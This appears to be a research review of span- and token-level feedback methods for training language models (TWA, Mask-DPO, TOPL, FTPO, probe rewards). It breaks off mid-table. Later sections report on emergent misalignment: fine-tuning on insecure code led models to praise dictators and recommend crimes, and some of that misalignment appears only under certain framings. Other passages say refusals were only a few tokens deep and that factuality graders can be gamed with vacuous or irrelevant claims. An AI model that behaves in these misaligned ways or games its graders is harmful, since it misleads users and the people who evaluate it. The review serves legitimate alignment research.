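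The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and A/B preferences means the model trained on stepwise edits should win about 73% of the time. The 22-point gap between stepwise edits and full rewrites corresponds to only 53% and isn't statistically significant. A full rewrite fixes every marked span at once and gives one preference for the whole response. The marks therefore helped mainly because they led to better answers to learn from. Training on each correction separately added little or nothing that this experiment could detect.

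The comparison with A/B preferences is flawed because the A/B model started from the untrained model, while all the other preference-trained models first learned to imitate the full rewrites. This may not matter much, since imitation alone barely changed the Elo score, but imitation could have made the later preference training more effective. The A/B model also used DPO, while the others used a different loss that had worked better for them in validation. DPO sometimes degenerated on the stepwise pairs, as expected from its instability on minimal pairs.

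The first edits offer a test of transfer within a response. There were as many pairs as in the reduced stepwise sample, and each pair also fixed one span, but always at the first disliked place. The model judge rated the model trained on first edits 167 Elo points lower than the one trained on the stepwise sample. Human ratings pointed in the same direction but were too noisy to be conclusive. One explanation for the gap is that a correction near the beginning does not carry over well to later parts of an answer. But later steps also start from partly improved text, so the two sets of pairs differ in more than the position of the fix.

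On 100 items that all four annotators annotated, agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible, though agreement on A/B preferences was moderate (0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator may accept an objection they hadn't thought to raise. Annotating a pair of answers took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than ranking them.

The new prompts meet the first test for a disposition, but they cover the same four kinds of document. The Elo scores also don't show whether the model became less wordy, more accurate or better in some other way.

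### Choosing what to penalise inside a span

A human mark often covers more words than the actual mistake. In "will definitely do you no harm", the word "harm" is a perfectly good continuation of "do you no". Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, address this in machine translation with a method called Training with Annotations (TWA). Its loss for a marked span is

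$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} = -w \log\left(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $w$ is the severity of the error, from 0.1 for minor punctuation to 5 for a major mistake. The model has to make the span as a whole unlikely but can choose which tokens to change.

The formula settles that choice in a useful way. Suppose the model gives "definitely" a probability of 20%, "harm" 95% and the other marked words nearly 100%. If each token had its own loss $-\log(1-p_t)$, the downward push on a token's score would equal $p_t$, so "harm" would get 0.95 and "definitely" only 0.20. With the span loss, the push is

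$$\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1-p_{\text{span}}}\,(1-p_t)$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the token probabilities, here 0.19. "Definitely" now gets 0.19 and "harm" gets 0.01. The penalty falls on the word where the model had real alternatives. The drawback is that a wrong word written with great confidence is largely protected if the span also contains an uncertain word, so a trainer should mark a confident error on its own.

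TWA imitates all text before the first error and ignores unmarked text after it. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations from earlier competitions, in which professional translators had marked errors, and tested on texts from a later competition. On an automatic error score, where lower is better, TWA improved the English–German model from 4.20 to 2.94. Imitating the same translations without using the marks reached 3.57, and DPO, using the sum of each translation's marks as its score, reached 3.79. On Chinese–English, TWA and DPO were about equal on this score, but TWA did much better on a second metric.

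Most of TWA's advantage over imitation in English–German came from ignoring text after an error. Leaving the marked words out of the loss lowered the error score from 3.57 to 3.49, penalising them lowered it to 3.33, and ignoring everything after the first error lowered it to 2.94. This last change did not improve Chinese–English. When the training data also included human reference translations, discarding every flawed translation and imitating the rest scored 2.95, close to TWA's 2.88, so using the marks to keep the good parts of flawed translations helped only slightly more.

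### Mask-DPO and new topics

Mask-DPO changes the DPO loss so that it ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each question, and an annotation model called ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences became the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

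$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{i \in \text{correct}(y_w)} s_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}(y_l)} s_j\right)\right]$$

where $s_i$ is the change in the log-probability of sentence $i$ since the reference model.

Like selective advantage, this loss doesn't reward the false promise in a preferred ibuprofen answer or penalise the sound explanation in a rejected one. Their shared weakness is that they can penalise the promise only in rejected answers.

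Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 others with no topics in common. They graded the answers with ANAH-v2, which measures the share of correct sentences, and FactScore, which splits each answer into individual facts and checks those.

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on whole answers | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

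The size of the improvement differs greatly between the two graders, but by both measures plain DPO achieved about two-thirds of it, and using marks on sentences added the remaining third. Other variants of DPO scored no higher than Mask-DPO on ANAH-v2. TDPO, which limits drift at each token, reached 71.0%, and SePO, which trains on selected tokens, reached 58.5%.

The ANAH-v2 figures deserve some suspicion. The model that labelled the training data also graded the results. This grader counts sentences with no factual content as correct, so a model being graded can raise its score by adding them. The paper's example about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, shows some of this. The trained model dropped details about carved hair and clothing, called the pendant's exact purpose poorly documented, and ended with a summary that repeated earlier points. FactScore gives less credit for such text, which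 may be one reason the gain was smaller on that metric.

### More topics, and nearer ones

The model's score on unseen topics depended on the variety of training topics as well as the number of questions. When Gu and colleagues trained it on a third of the data, it scored 65.0% with 894 topics and three questions on each, and 69.0% with all 2,682 topics and one question on each. With two-thirds of the data, it scored 71.6% with fewer topics and 73.0% with more. The toy model of shared weights predicts this pattern.

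They also tested whether distance from the training topics matters. For each test topic, they found the closest training topics in the model's own internal representations, then trained one model on the nearer half of the data and another on the farther half. The model trained on the nearer half scored 73.4%, and the other scored 68.9%. When they measured distance using other models' representations, the gap was less than one point, about the same as for a random split. A second base model, InternLM2-7B, showed a smaller gap of 2.4 points when they used its own representations.

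This supports Ren and Sutherland's view that what counts as similar depends on the model. But distance had a modest effect, since training on the farther half raised the score from its starting 49.2% by about four-fifths as much as training on the nearer half. That is encouraging for general transfer, although both halves consisted of the same kind of encyclopedic question, and neither contained anything as remote as a software patch.

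Gu and colleagues propose that training changes the model's knowledge by separating facts about related topics that the model had confused. As evidence, they sampled many answers to each question and kept the most factual one.

| Answers sampled per question | Before training | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

The paper argues that the two columns would converge if training had only made good answers more frequent, and it takes the remaining gap as evidence of a deeper change. But the gap narrows from 22.9 points to 13.1. The untrained model's best answer out of 16 already scores higher than a single answer from the trained model, so much of the improvement could come from choosing answers that the model could write before training. ANAH-v2 both selects the best answers and grades them, and vague sentences count as correct,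 so the experiment can't establish that the model's knowledge changed.

### Fewer errors or fewer facts

Biographies were a harder test because the training data contained no prompts asking for them. Gu and colleagues compared Mask-DPO with FactTune, an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs of whole responses and treats the more factual one as preferred. They used FactScore to grade 183 biographies.

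| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong facts but also lost more than a quarter of the correct ones, so part of the improvement in the percentage of correct facts comes from saying less. The model also became somewhat better at leaving out wrong facts rather than correct ones. Each biography contained 21 fewer facts, and wrong facts made up 78% of this net reduction, compared with 65% of the facts in the original biographies.

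FactTune was more selective. It removed about 8.5 facts per biography, 89% of them wrong, and scored within 1.4 percentage points of Mask-DPO while keeping nearly all the correct facts. It had an advantage because its training preferences were also chosen using FactScore. Still, the result gives little reason to think that marking sentences transfers better to new kinds of writing than judging whole responses. For a patient, the choice between the two would depend on how harmful an omission would be, since an ibuprofen answer that loses a true warning along with a false promise may be no safer.

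This trade-off was less evident on the original test questions. FactScore counted 5.9 correct facts per answer after training, compared with 5.95 before, while wrong facts fell from 21.3 to 18.6. The loss of correct facts was therefore largest in the kind of writing least like the training data. Something like general caution may have transferred to that writing along with factual accuracy.

Training can prevent a loss of detail by rewarding detail explicitly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct facts by 10.9 percentage points but cut the level of detail by more than a quarter. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded the number of correct facts raised the share by 23.1 points over the starting model and increased detail by 23%.

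However, such results have been hard to repeat. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports independent reproductions of five methods, including this one. With a tenth of the original training steps, this method raised the share of correct facts in biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of correct facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The shorter training may explain the difference, so the reproduction doesn't refute the original result.

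Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Mask-DPO used, and tested them on the same biographies, instructions and short questions. No method significantly improved the model, except in two cases in long-form writing. One of the five, FactAlign, uses both sentence-level and whole-response labels. Its published gain was 24.8 points, but the version that Amatya and colleagues retrained lost 2.6 points in the original set-up. They had left out a mixture of general training data, and FactAlign's developers had also seen a small loss without it. The released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from.

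The reproduction did not include Mask-DPO, so nobody has independently confirmed or contradicted its results. But the warning about graders still applies to it. Common factuality scores count any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the share of correct claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. So a model can raise its score by leaving out risky claims or by adding safe, irrelevant ones.

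### Learning to recognise wrong tokens

Some of the best evidence that token labels can change unmarked text comes from TOPL, a method that never trains the model to write anything. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) took summaries with deliberately inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November", and trained a model to predict whether each token was correct. The training changed only a small set of added weights and a temporary classifier. They then removed the classifier, kept the added weights and had the model write summaries as usual.

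The model's summaries were more faithful to their source documents on 11 datasets it had not trained on. Since training never rewarded or penalised the choice of a word, the summaries must have improved through the weights that writing shared with the classification task. Huang and colleagues found that one part of the added weights separated correct tokens from wrong ones, while another pushed the model's internal state towards or away from faithful text. Strengthening the second part made the summaries more factual.

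The TOPL experiments also included a control that Mask-DPO only partly provides: a matching method that used the same kind of training but labelled each summary as a whole. This method did not bring similar benefits. TOPL had the best average on two of the three models tested, ahead of DPO and TDPO, and was competitive on the third. Shorter summaries could not explain the gains.

A second control assigned token labels at random. Two of the models did much worse with these than with the real labels, as expected, but Qwen3-8B still improved over its starting point. At least for that model, part of the improvement doesn't depend on accurate labels, so comparing only with the untrained model would overstate the value of marking errors.

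TOPL also did best in translation, but Huang and colleagues trained a separate model on marked translations for that task. This shows that the method works for a second task, but not that training a model on marked summaries makes it a more faithful translator, which would be much stronger evidence of a disposition.

### Corrections in the text and in the weights

A correction can also carry over to later text without any training, because the model reads it before writing the next words. The annotation tool onPanda, which the AI company StepFun described in September 2026, relies on this. An annotator finds the first wrong token and picks a replacement from the model's own suggestions or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. Yang, Liu and colleagues note in *onPanda* (2026) that an error often recurs within a response, and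 that fixing its first occurrence usually keeps the continuation consistent with the fix.

In a small trial with three annotators and 21 image descriptions, the median correction took 330 seconds with onPanda and 681 seconds with ordinary editing. StepFun's annotators have since made about 388,000 corrections in production. The models wrote 97.0% of the tokens in the accepted responses, so the data stays close to what they would write on their own. This should matter for training, because Gu and colleagues got much weaker results when they built their preference pairs from another model's answers (59.4% rather than 77.5%).

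Annotators agreed more than they had on the disliked spans, but two annotators still chose exactly the same first wrong token only 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. In a test on similar data, GPT-6 found the annotator's position in 24% of flawed responses, so language models are not yet good substitutes for annotators. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether training on the corrections improves a model, so for now onPanda offers only a cheaper way to collect local feedback.

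The AI company Goodfire has measured the two effects of correction separately. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to repair its own false claims, using rewards from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The training works in three steps:

1. Probes find the factual claims in a long answer and flag those that are probably false.
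2. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim, and writes a short repair.
3. Another probe estimates whether the repair succeeded, and the model earns a reward if the repair is also clear and on topic.

The reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for training to defeat the probes by changing the trained model's activations.

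The full system, which chose the best of 32 repairs for each claim, reduced the model's false claims by 58%. Inserting repairs into the answer while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction. The repairs themselves accounted for another 13 points, and only 10 came from a change in how the trained model wrote without any repairs. Corrections already in the answer therefore affected later text much more than training the model to make corrections did.

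The 10% reduction is still evidence of transfer, because the model earned rewards only for repairs in a separate prompt, yet it made fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Those answers contained about as many claims as before training (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so the model didn't improve by saying less. About 15 claims in a typical answer from the original model were unsupported, so the reduction amounts to one or two per answer. The model's word probabilities also changed 10–20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, which suggests a somewhat targeted effect, although the difference varied a good deal between training runs.

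Training hardly changed scores on most of the ten standard benchmarks, though MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. A judge model comparing pairs of answers chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so there was no obvious loss of completeness or clarity.

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on biographies, medicine, law and citations, which were all training subjects too. The experiment therefore shows that learning to repair claims carries over to writing them, but it doesn't test whether the learning carries over to new fields. It also had no comparison model trained on whole-answer factuality scores, which might have reduced false claims just as much. A stronger test would leave medicine out of the training data, train one model on repairs and another on whole-answer scores, and count the false claims each makes when a patient asks about ibuprofen.

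## Corrections designed to stay local

Final-token preference optimization (FTPO) is designed to remove one habit from a model and leave everything else alone. In its main test, it removed 83–92% of a list of overused phrases from a model's stories with almost no loss of quality. DPO, trained on the same single-token data, removed slightly fewer and made the writing clearly worse. Feedback on a single token therefore doesn't keep an update small by itself, and much of FTPO's precision comes from limits on how much training may change the model.

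### One rejected token and its alternatives

Language models repeat certain names and phrases far more often than people do. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as in human text. They put the most overused words and short phrases on a banlist, then let the model write while a program watches for them. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. Each such event supplies a training example with three parts:

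- the text up to the banned phrase, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- the rejected token, which is the first token of the banned phrase, here "Elara"
- several alternatives that the model also considered plausible, here "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The faulty token in a banned phrase sometimes comes after the first one. If the banlist contained "will definitely do you no harm", the text would stop after "three days of ibuprofen" and the rejected token would be "will", which could also begin "will irritate some people's stomachs". A trainer would do better to ban "definitely" on its own.

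### The three loss terms

FTPO works on logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Let $z_v$ be the logit of vocabulary item $v$ at the point where the text stops, $r$ the rejected token and $C$ the set of alternatives. The preference term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\big(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1,\, \max\left(0,\, \frac{m - (z_c - z_r)}{m}\right)\right)$$

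It raises each alternative's logit relative to the rejected token's until the alternative leads by the margin $m$, which is 2 by default. The weight $w_c$ is then zero, and this stops. DPO has no such cut-off, so the two logits can keep moving apart throughout training.

The other two terms anchor the logits to their values in the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\; 0\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \big(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

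Here $T$ contains the rejected token and its alternatives, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. Tokens in $T$ can move by up to $\tau = 0.5$ without penalty, and further movement incurs only a light penalty. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$.

Suppose "Elara" starts at 60% and the four alternatives at 3% each. Each alternative has to gain 5 logits relative to "Elara" to reach the margin. Lowering "Elara" by 3.7 and raising the alternatives by 1.3 does this with the smallest penalty under the target anchor. The table shows the result. It includes "Lyra", an invented example of a cliché that is neither on the banlist nor among the alternatives.

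| Next token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elara" | −3.7 | 60% | 2% |
| each of the four alternatives | +1.3 | 3% | 15% |
| "Lyra" | 0 | 12% | 16% |
| all other tokens together | 0 | 16% | 22% |

"Lyra" is now the most likely name, although its logit hasn't moved, because the probability that "Elara" lost is redistributed among the other tokens. Paech and colleagues anchor logits instead of probabilities on purpose. A KL penalty would treat the increased probability of "Lyra" and every other untargeted token as drift and push their logits down to compensate. The logit anchor avoids this, but it also doesn't stop an unlisted cliché from gaining some of the freed probability.

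The anchor on the rest of the vocabulary is also an average, so it penalizes broad drift much more than a large change in one token. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, changing the logit of one untargeted token by 2 adds only 0.4 × 4 / 200,000, or 0.000008, to the loss.

Paech and colleagues also restricted which weights could change. They trained an adapter (a set of added weights) on only Gemma's last five layers and output layer, and froze the other layers. Training stopped once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 85% of comparisons.

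### What the limits on the update contributed

The table gives the results for Gemma-3-12B. Language models assigned the two quality scores, which are out of 100. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is compared with the original model's. The long stories were about 30,000 tokens.

| Training | Banlist size | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long-story quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
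| None | | | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The test prompts did not appear in the training data, and a separate set of 96 writing prompts gave similar results, so the correction meets the first criterion for a disposition. The model trained with FTPO scored within about a point of the original model on school mathematics and within about three points on general knowledge.

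The comparison with DPO is close to a controlled experiment on locality, since both methods learned from the same positions, although DPO used only one alternative per example. Part of DPO's damage also came from letting the model move too far from its reference. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1, which holds the model closer, kept DPO's quality loss below 1%, but DPO then removed only 75% of the phrases on a 1,000-item banlist. FTPO removed 94% of them with little loss of quality.

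Paech and colleagues then weakened two of the safeguards, one at a time, and trained until the alternatives won 95% of comparisons. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which effectively disables it, cut writing quality from 67.8 to 19.6 and made the model repeat single words. Removing the anchor on the rejected token and its alternatives cut quality to 39.7. The paper's text attributes a 71% loss to removing this anchor, but its figures show that loss for the margin and about 41% for the anchor. An anchor eight times the usual strength kept the logits close to the reference, but the alternatives then won only 74% of comparisons.

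These ablations did not test the anchor on the rest of the vocabulary or the frozen layers, the two safeguards that most directly protect unmarked text. There is some indirect evidence about freezing layers. Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition after preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer. This more restricted update was safer but less effective, with FTPO removing only 66% of the banned phrases.

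Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, applies FTPO to reasoning models that repeat a passage until they run out of space. The rejected token is the one that starts the first repeat, often an ordinary word such as "the", "So" or "Wait". Liquid AI trained adapters throughout the network, with no frozen layers, and stopped training much earlier, when the alternatives beat the rejected token about 35% of the time. The share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its own 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B.

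Benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the model no longer getting stuck before it reached an answer. A local fix can thus greatly improve results without teaching the model anything new about mathematics or code. Stopping training early seems to have mattered a good deal, since longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops.

### Asking for a banned phrase

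A model that has stopped using a phrase by default should still be able to write it when there is a good reason. For example, if a patient asks whether a leaflet is right to say that ibuprofen "will definitely do you no harm", the model has to be able to quote those words to correct them.

Paech and colleagues tested whether a model could still use a banned phrase on request by asking for a 500-word story that used one exactly three times. They report that their methods can suppress more than 90% of banned phrases in ordinary writing and still allow them when the prompt requires them.

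Corrections can stay local partly because a shift of a few logits reverses a choice between plausible alternatives but not one that the prompt has practically settled. In the paper's example of a request for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.05%, a lead of 7.6 logits. A shift as large as the one in the "Elara" example would reduce the lead to 2.6 logits, and "Tapestry" would still be about 13 times as likely as "Mural".

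The test rules out crude damage that leaves the model unable to write the phrase at all. It doesn't distinguish a general disposition from a local fix, because a model with a general preference for fresh wording would also use a cliché on request.

### Clichés that nobody listed

The second test for a disposition is whether unlisted variants also become rarer or instead replace the listed phrases. FTPO's suppression rates count only phrases on the banlist, so they can't show which happens. *Antislop* doesn't measure this directly, although some of its appendices are relevant.

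One is the configuration file for the 2,000-phrase banlist. According to a comment in the file, extra rounds of data collection catch clichés that emerge after the first ones are banned, so the developers expected new clichés to replace some of the banned ones. But the file sets the number of phrases to add in later rounds to zero, so any clichés that emerged in that run were not added to the list.

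Another appendix suggests the opposite. Paech and colleagues made a new list of the words and phrases the trained model overused most, and it was closer to the human authors' lists than any other tested model's list was. This is encouraging, but the comparison considers only which patterns a model overuses and in what order. Removing the clichés that models share would alone make a model look less like the others, even if it had begun to rely just as heavily on new ones.

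An outside test gives a mixed answer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared the ordinary Gemma 3 27B with a version trained by FTPO, using about 200 stories from each in four languages. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 9.1% to 4.4%. The individual names behaved quite differently:

| Name | Characters, ordinary model | Characters, FTPO model |
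|---|---|---|
| Tiber | 68 | 47 |
| Elara | 42 | below the top three |
| Elias | 20 | 18 |
| Flora | below the top three | 15 |

The name Elara became much less common, Elias hardly changed, and Flora rose into the top three. Tiber fell by about a third but was still the most common name. We don't know whether Tiber was on the banlist, so we can't say whether it was an unlisted cliché that declined or a listed one that remained common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that new favourites became more common as the banned names became less so, but overall repetition halved, so replacement can't have cancelled the whole benefit.

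The stories in other languages suggest that the model learned to avoid particular tokens. The ordinary model used "Elara" 14 times in its German stories, and the FTPO model used it three times at most. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that repetition in sentence openings had halved in English, while the most overused Spanish opening was unchanged. A token-level fix would produce this pattern if the training stories were in English, as the prompts for the 12-billion-parameter model were. "Elara" is the same string in German, whereas a Spanish cliché shares few tokens with its English counterpart. A general aversion to stock phrases should have affected both the name and the Spanish opening. The counts are small and come from one run per model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

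Replacement also occurs without training. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told the ordinary Gemma in the prompt to avoid its 20 favourite names, "Hemlock" appeared 44 times. Liquid AI found that after one round of FTPO training, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, so it recommends further rounds aimed at the new failures.

Some habits, such as the "not X, but Y" construction, have no fixed wording to ban. The program that watches for banned phrases can block this construction with a search pattern, but Paech and colleagues report no FTPO model trained on it. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) used supervised fine-tuning of an adapter to remove it almost entirely from Italian text, and could restore it to the human rate by scaling down the adapter's effect. That control may be useful because, in a small English sample, models used the construction about twice as often as people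 in speeches but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Suppressing it everywhere would make those answers even less human-like.

### Safety training that changed mainly the opening

Feedback on whole responses can also produce a narrow change, even when nobody designed it to. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that the safety training of models such as Llama-2 and Gemma had acted mostly on the first few tokens of a response. The models had learned to begin with a refusal, but if a response began some other way, they continued much as they would have before safety training. To protect what the safety training had achieved, Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the model's predictions at early positions from changing much.

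*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the narrowness with a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model can already continue an opening consistently once it is long enough, so training has little to correct later in the response. Suppose the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later word, once the refusal has begun, 98%. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a word's score is one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one.

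*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the structure of the loss in all such training, in which early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger gradients. That explanation seems too general, because supervised fine-tuning on mathematics changed predictions throughout the response in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments. This result fits better with an explanation based on how predictable the later tokens already were.

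The models also seem to recognise harmful text in cases where they don't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart from that state as the response grew longer. Safety training had apparently taught the model to act on this recognition mainly at the start of a response.

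More recent safety training also affects tokens later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of unsafe responses. Total suppression was about three times as large as under standard DPO, and average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety and finds large changes throughout their responses to safety prompts, but very small ones on general prompts. The shallow pattern of 2024 therefore came from how developers trained those models, and whole-response feedback doesn't have to produce it.

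### Local in which respect

A correction can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The model in *SAVeR$^2$* changed throughout its responses but only on one subject, while the models Qi and colleagues studied had changed mainly at the start of their responses. FTPO changes few words but does so in many contexts, so "Elara" becomes rarer in stories outside the training data.

In FTPO, the feedback selects which tokens should move, the margin limits how far they move, and the anchors hold other tokens in place. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model trained with FTPO, explains that the loss terms confine the update to the choice between the rejected token and its alternatives. However, this applies only at the positions in the training data. The anchors don't constrain the model's predictions in a medical answer or a computer program, which the update could still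 change through shared weights. To limit those effects too, a developer has to freeze layers, stop training early or add a KL penalty on unrelated text.

The same limits hinder a trainer who wants to instill a general disposition. If FTPO rejects "definitely" in answers about ibuprofen, the word will probably become rarer in other medical answers too. But unless "certainly" is also on the banlist, the anchor keeps its logit near the original value, so its probability rises along with those of the other remaining tokens. The trainer can ban "certainly" next, then "without question", and still end up with a model that only avoids the listed words.

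DPO's results on the same data show that feedback on single tokens can have wide effects when the constraints are loose, but Paech and colleagues measured only harmful ones, repetition and a poorer vocabulary. They did not check whether the DPO model also used fewer unlisted clichés. Counting those in both models would show whether loosening the constraints also makes the intended improvement generalize or only causes harm.

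## Narrow training data that changes broad behaviour, and the tokens responsible

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of flawed answer can make it behave badly on subjects outside the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is the clearest evidence that narrow training can produce a general disposition. A minority of the tokens may cause most of the effect, since Masud and Parvez, in *TAME* (2026), nearly eliminated the misalignment in two small models by leaving 40% of the tokens out of the loss. But almost all of the evidence comes from training on whole responses, so it doesn't show that feedback on a single span would affect behaviour as broadly.

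### The same code with a different request

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published an extended account in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

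The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The loss covered the same answers in both cases, so what a model learns from a token depends on the text before it. By the same logic, training a model to write "will definitely do you no harm" to a patient might change its behaviour more broadly than training it to write the same words for a nursing teacher who wants an example of bad advice.

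In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control data and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they added text about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the added text had almost no effect (0.3%), so the educational framing of the training data seems to have prevented misalignment in GPT-4o and partly hidden it in GPT-4.1.

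Nadaf tested whether framing affected the first update of training. He took the inner product of that update with the gradient of a preference for misaligned answers, the same kind of product that links a marked token to an unmarked one. With identical code, the insecure version pushed about 7% harder towards misaligned answers than the educational one. But ordinary chat data pushed harder still, and after training, the educational models gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure ones (4.5–8.0% compared with 1.8–5.2%). These were versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. The framing control is therefore good evidence about some models, but it does not establish a general rule.

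### Why a general solution can win

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in a paper for ICLR 2026, asked why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They obtained the narrow solution only by adding a KL penalty on changes in other domains. They then compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency (how low the training loss gets for a weight change of a given size) and stability (how well the solution withstands small disturbances to the weights). *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that the general solution did better on both. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

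The toy model of shared weights shows how this can happen. Its features are reassurance, medicine and programming, so the ibuprofen answer is (1,1,0) and the software patch is (1,0,1). Suppose training must raise the promise's score by 2 for ibuprofen.

| Solution | Change in the three weights | Size of the change | Effect on ibuprofen | Effect on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | +2 | +1 |
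| narrow | (0.67, 1.33, −0.67) | 1.63 | +2 | 0 |

Each row is the smallest change that has the stated effects. The narrow solution has to be 15% larger because it must cancel the effect of the shared feature in the patch context. A narrow change of size 1.41 would raise the ibuprofen score by 1.73 instead of 2. If the trainer then stops protecting the patch context and continues to train on ibuprofen, each update is again a multiple of (1,1,0), and the patch score starts to rise.

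Real training also seems to favour the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, hoping one would lead to a narrower result. None gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their model and dataset combinations, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

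Kaczér and colleagues had more success when they changed the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and counted misaligned answers both to general questions and to new medical ones.

| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
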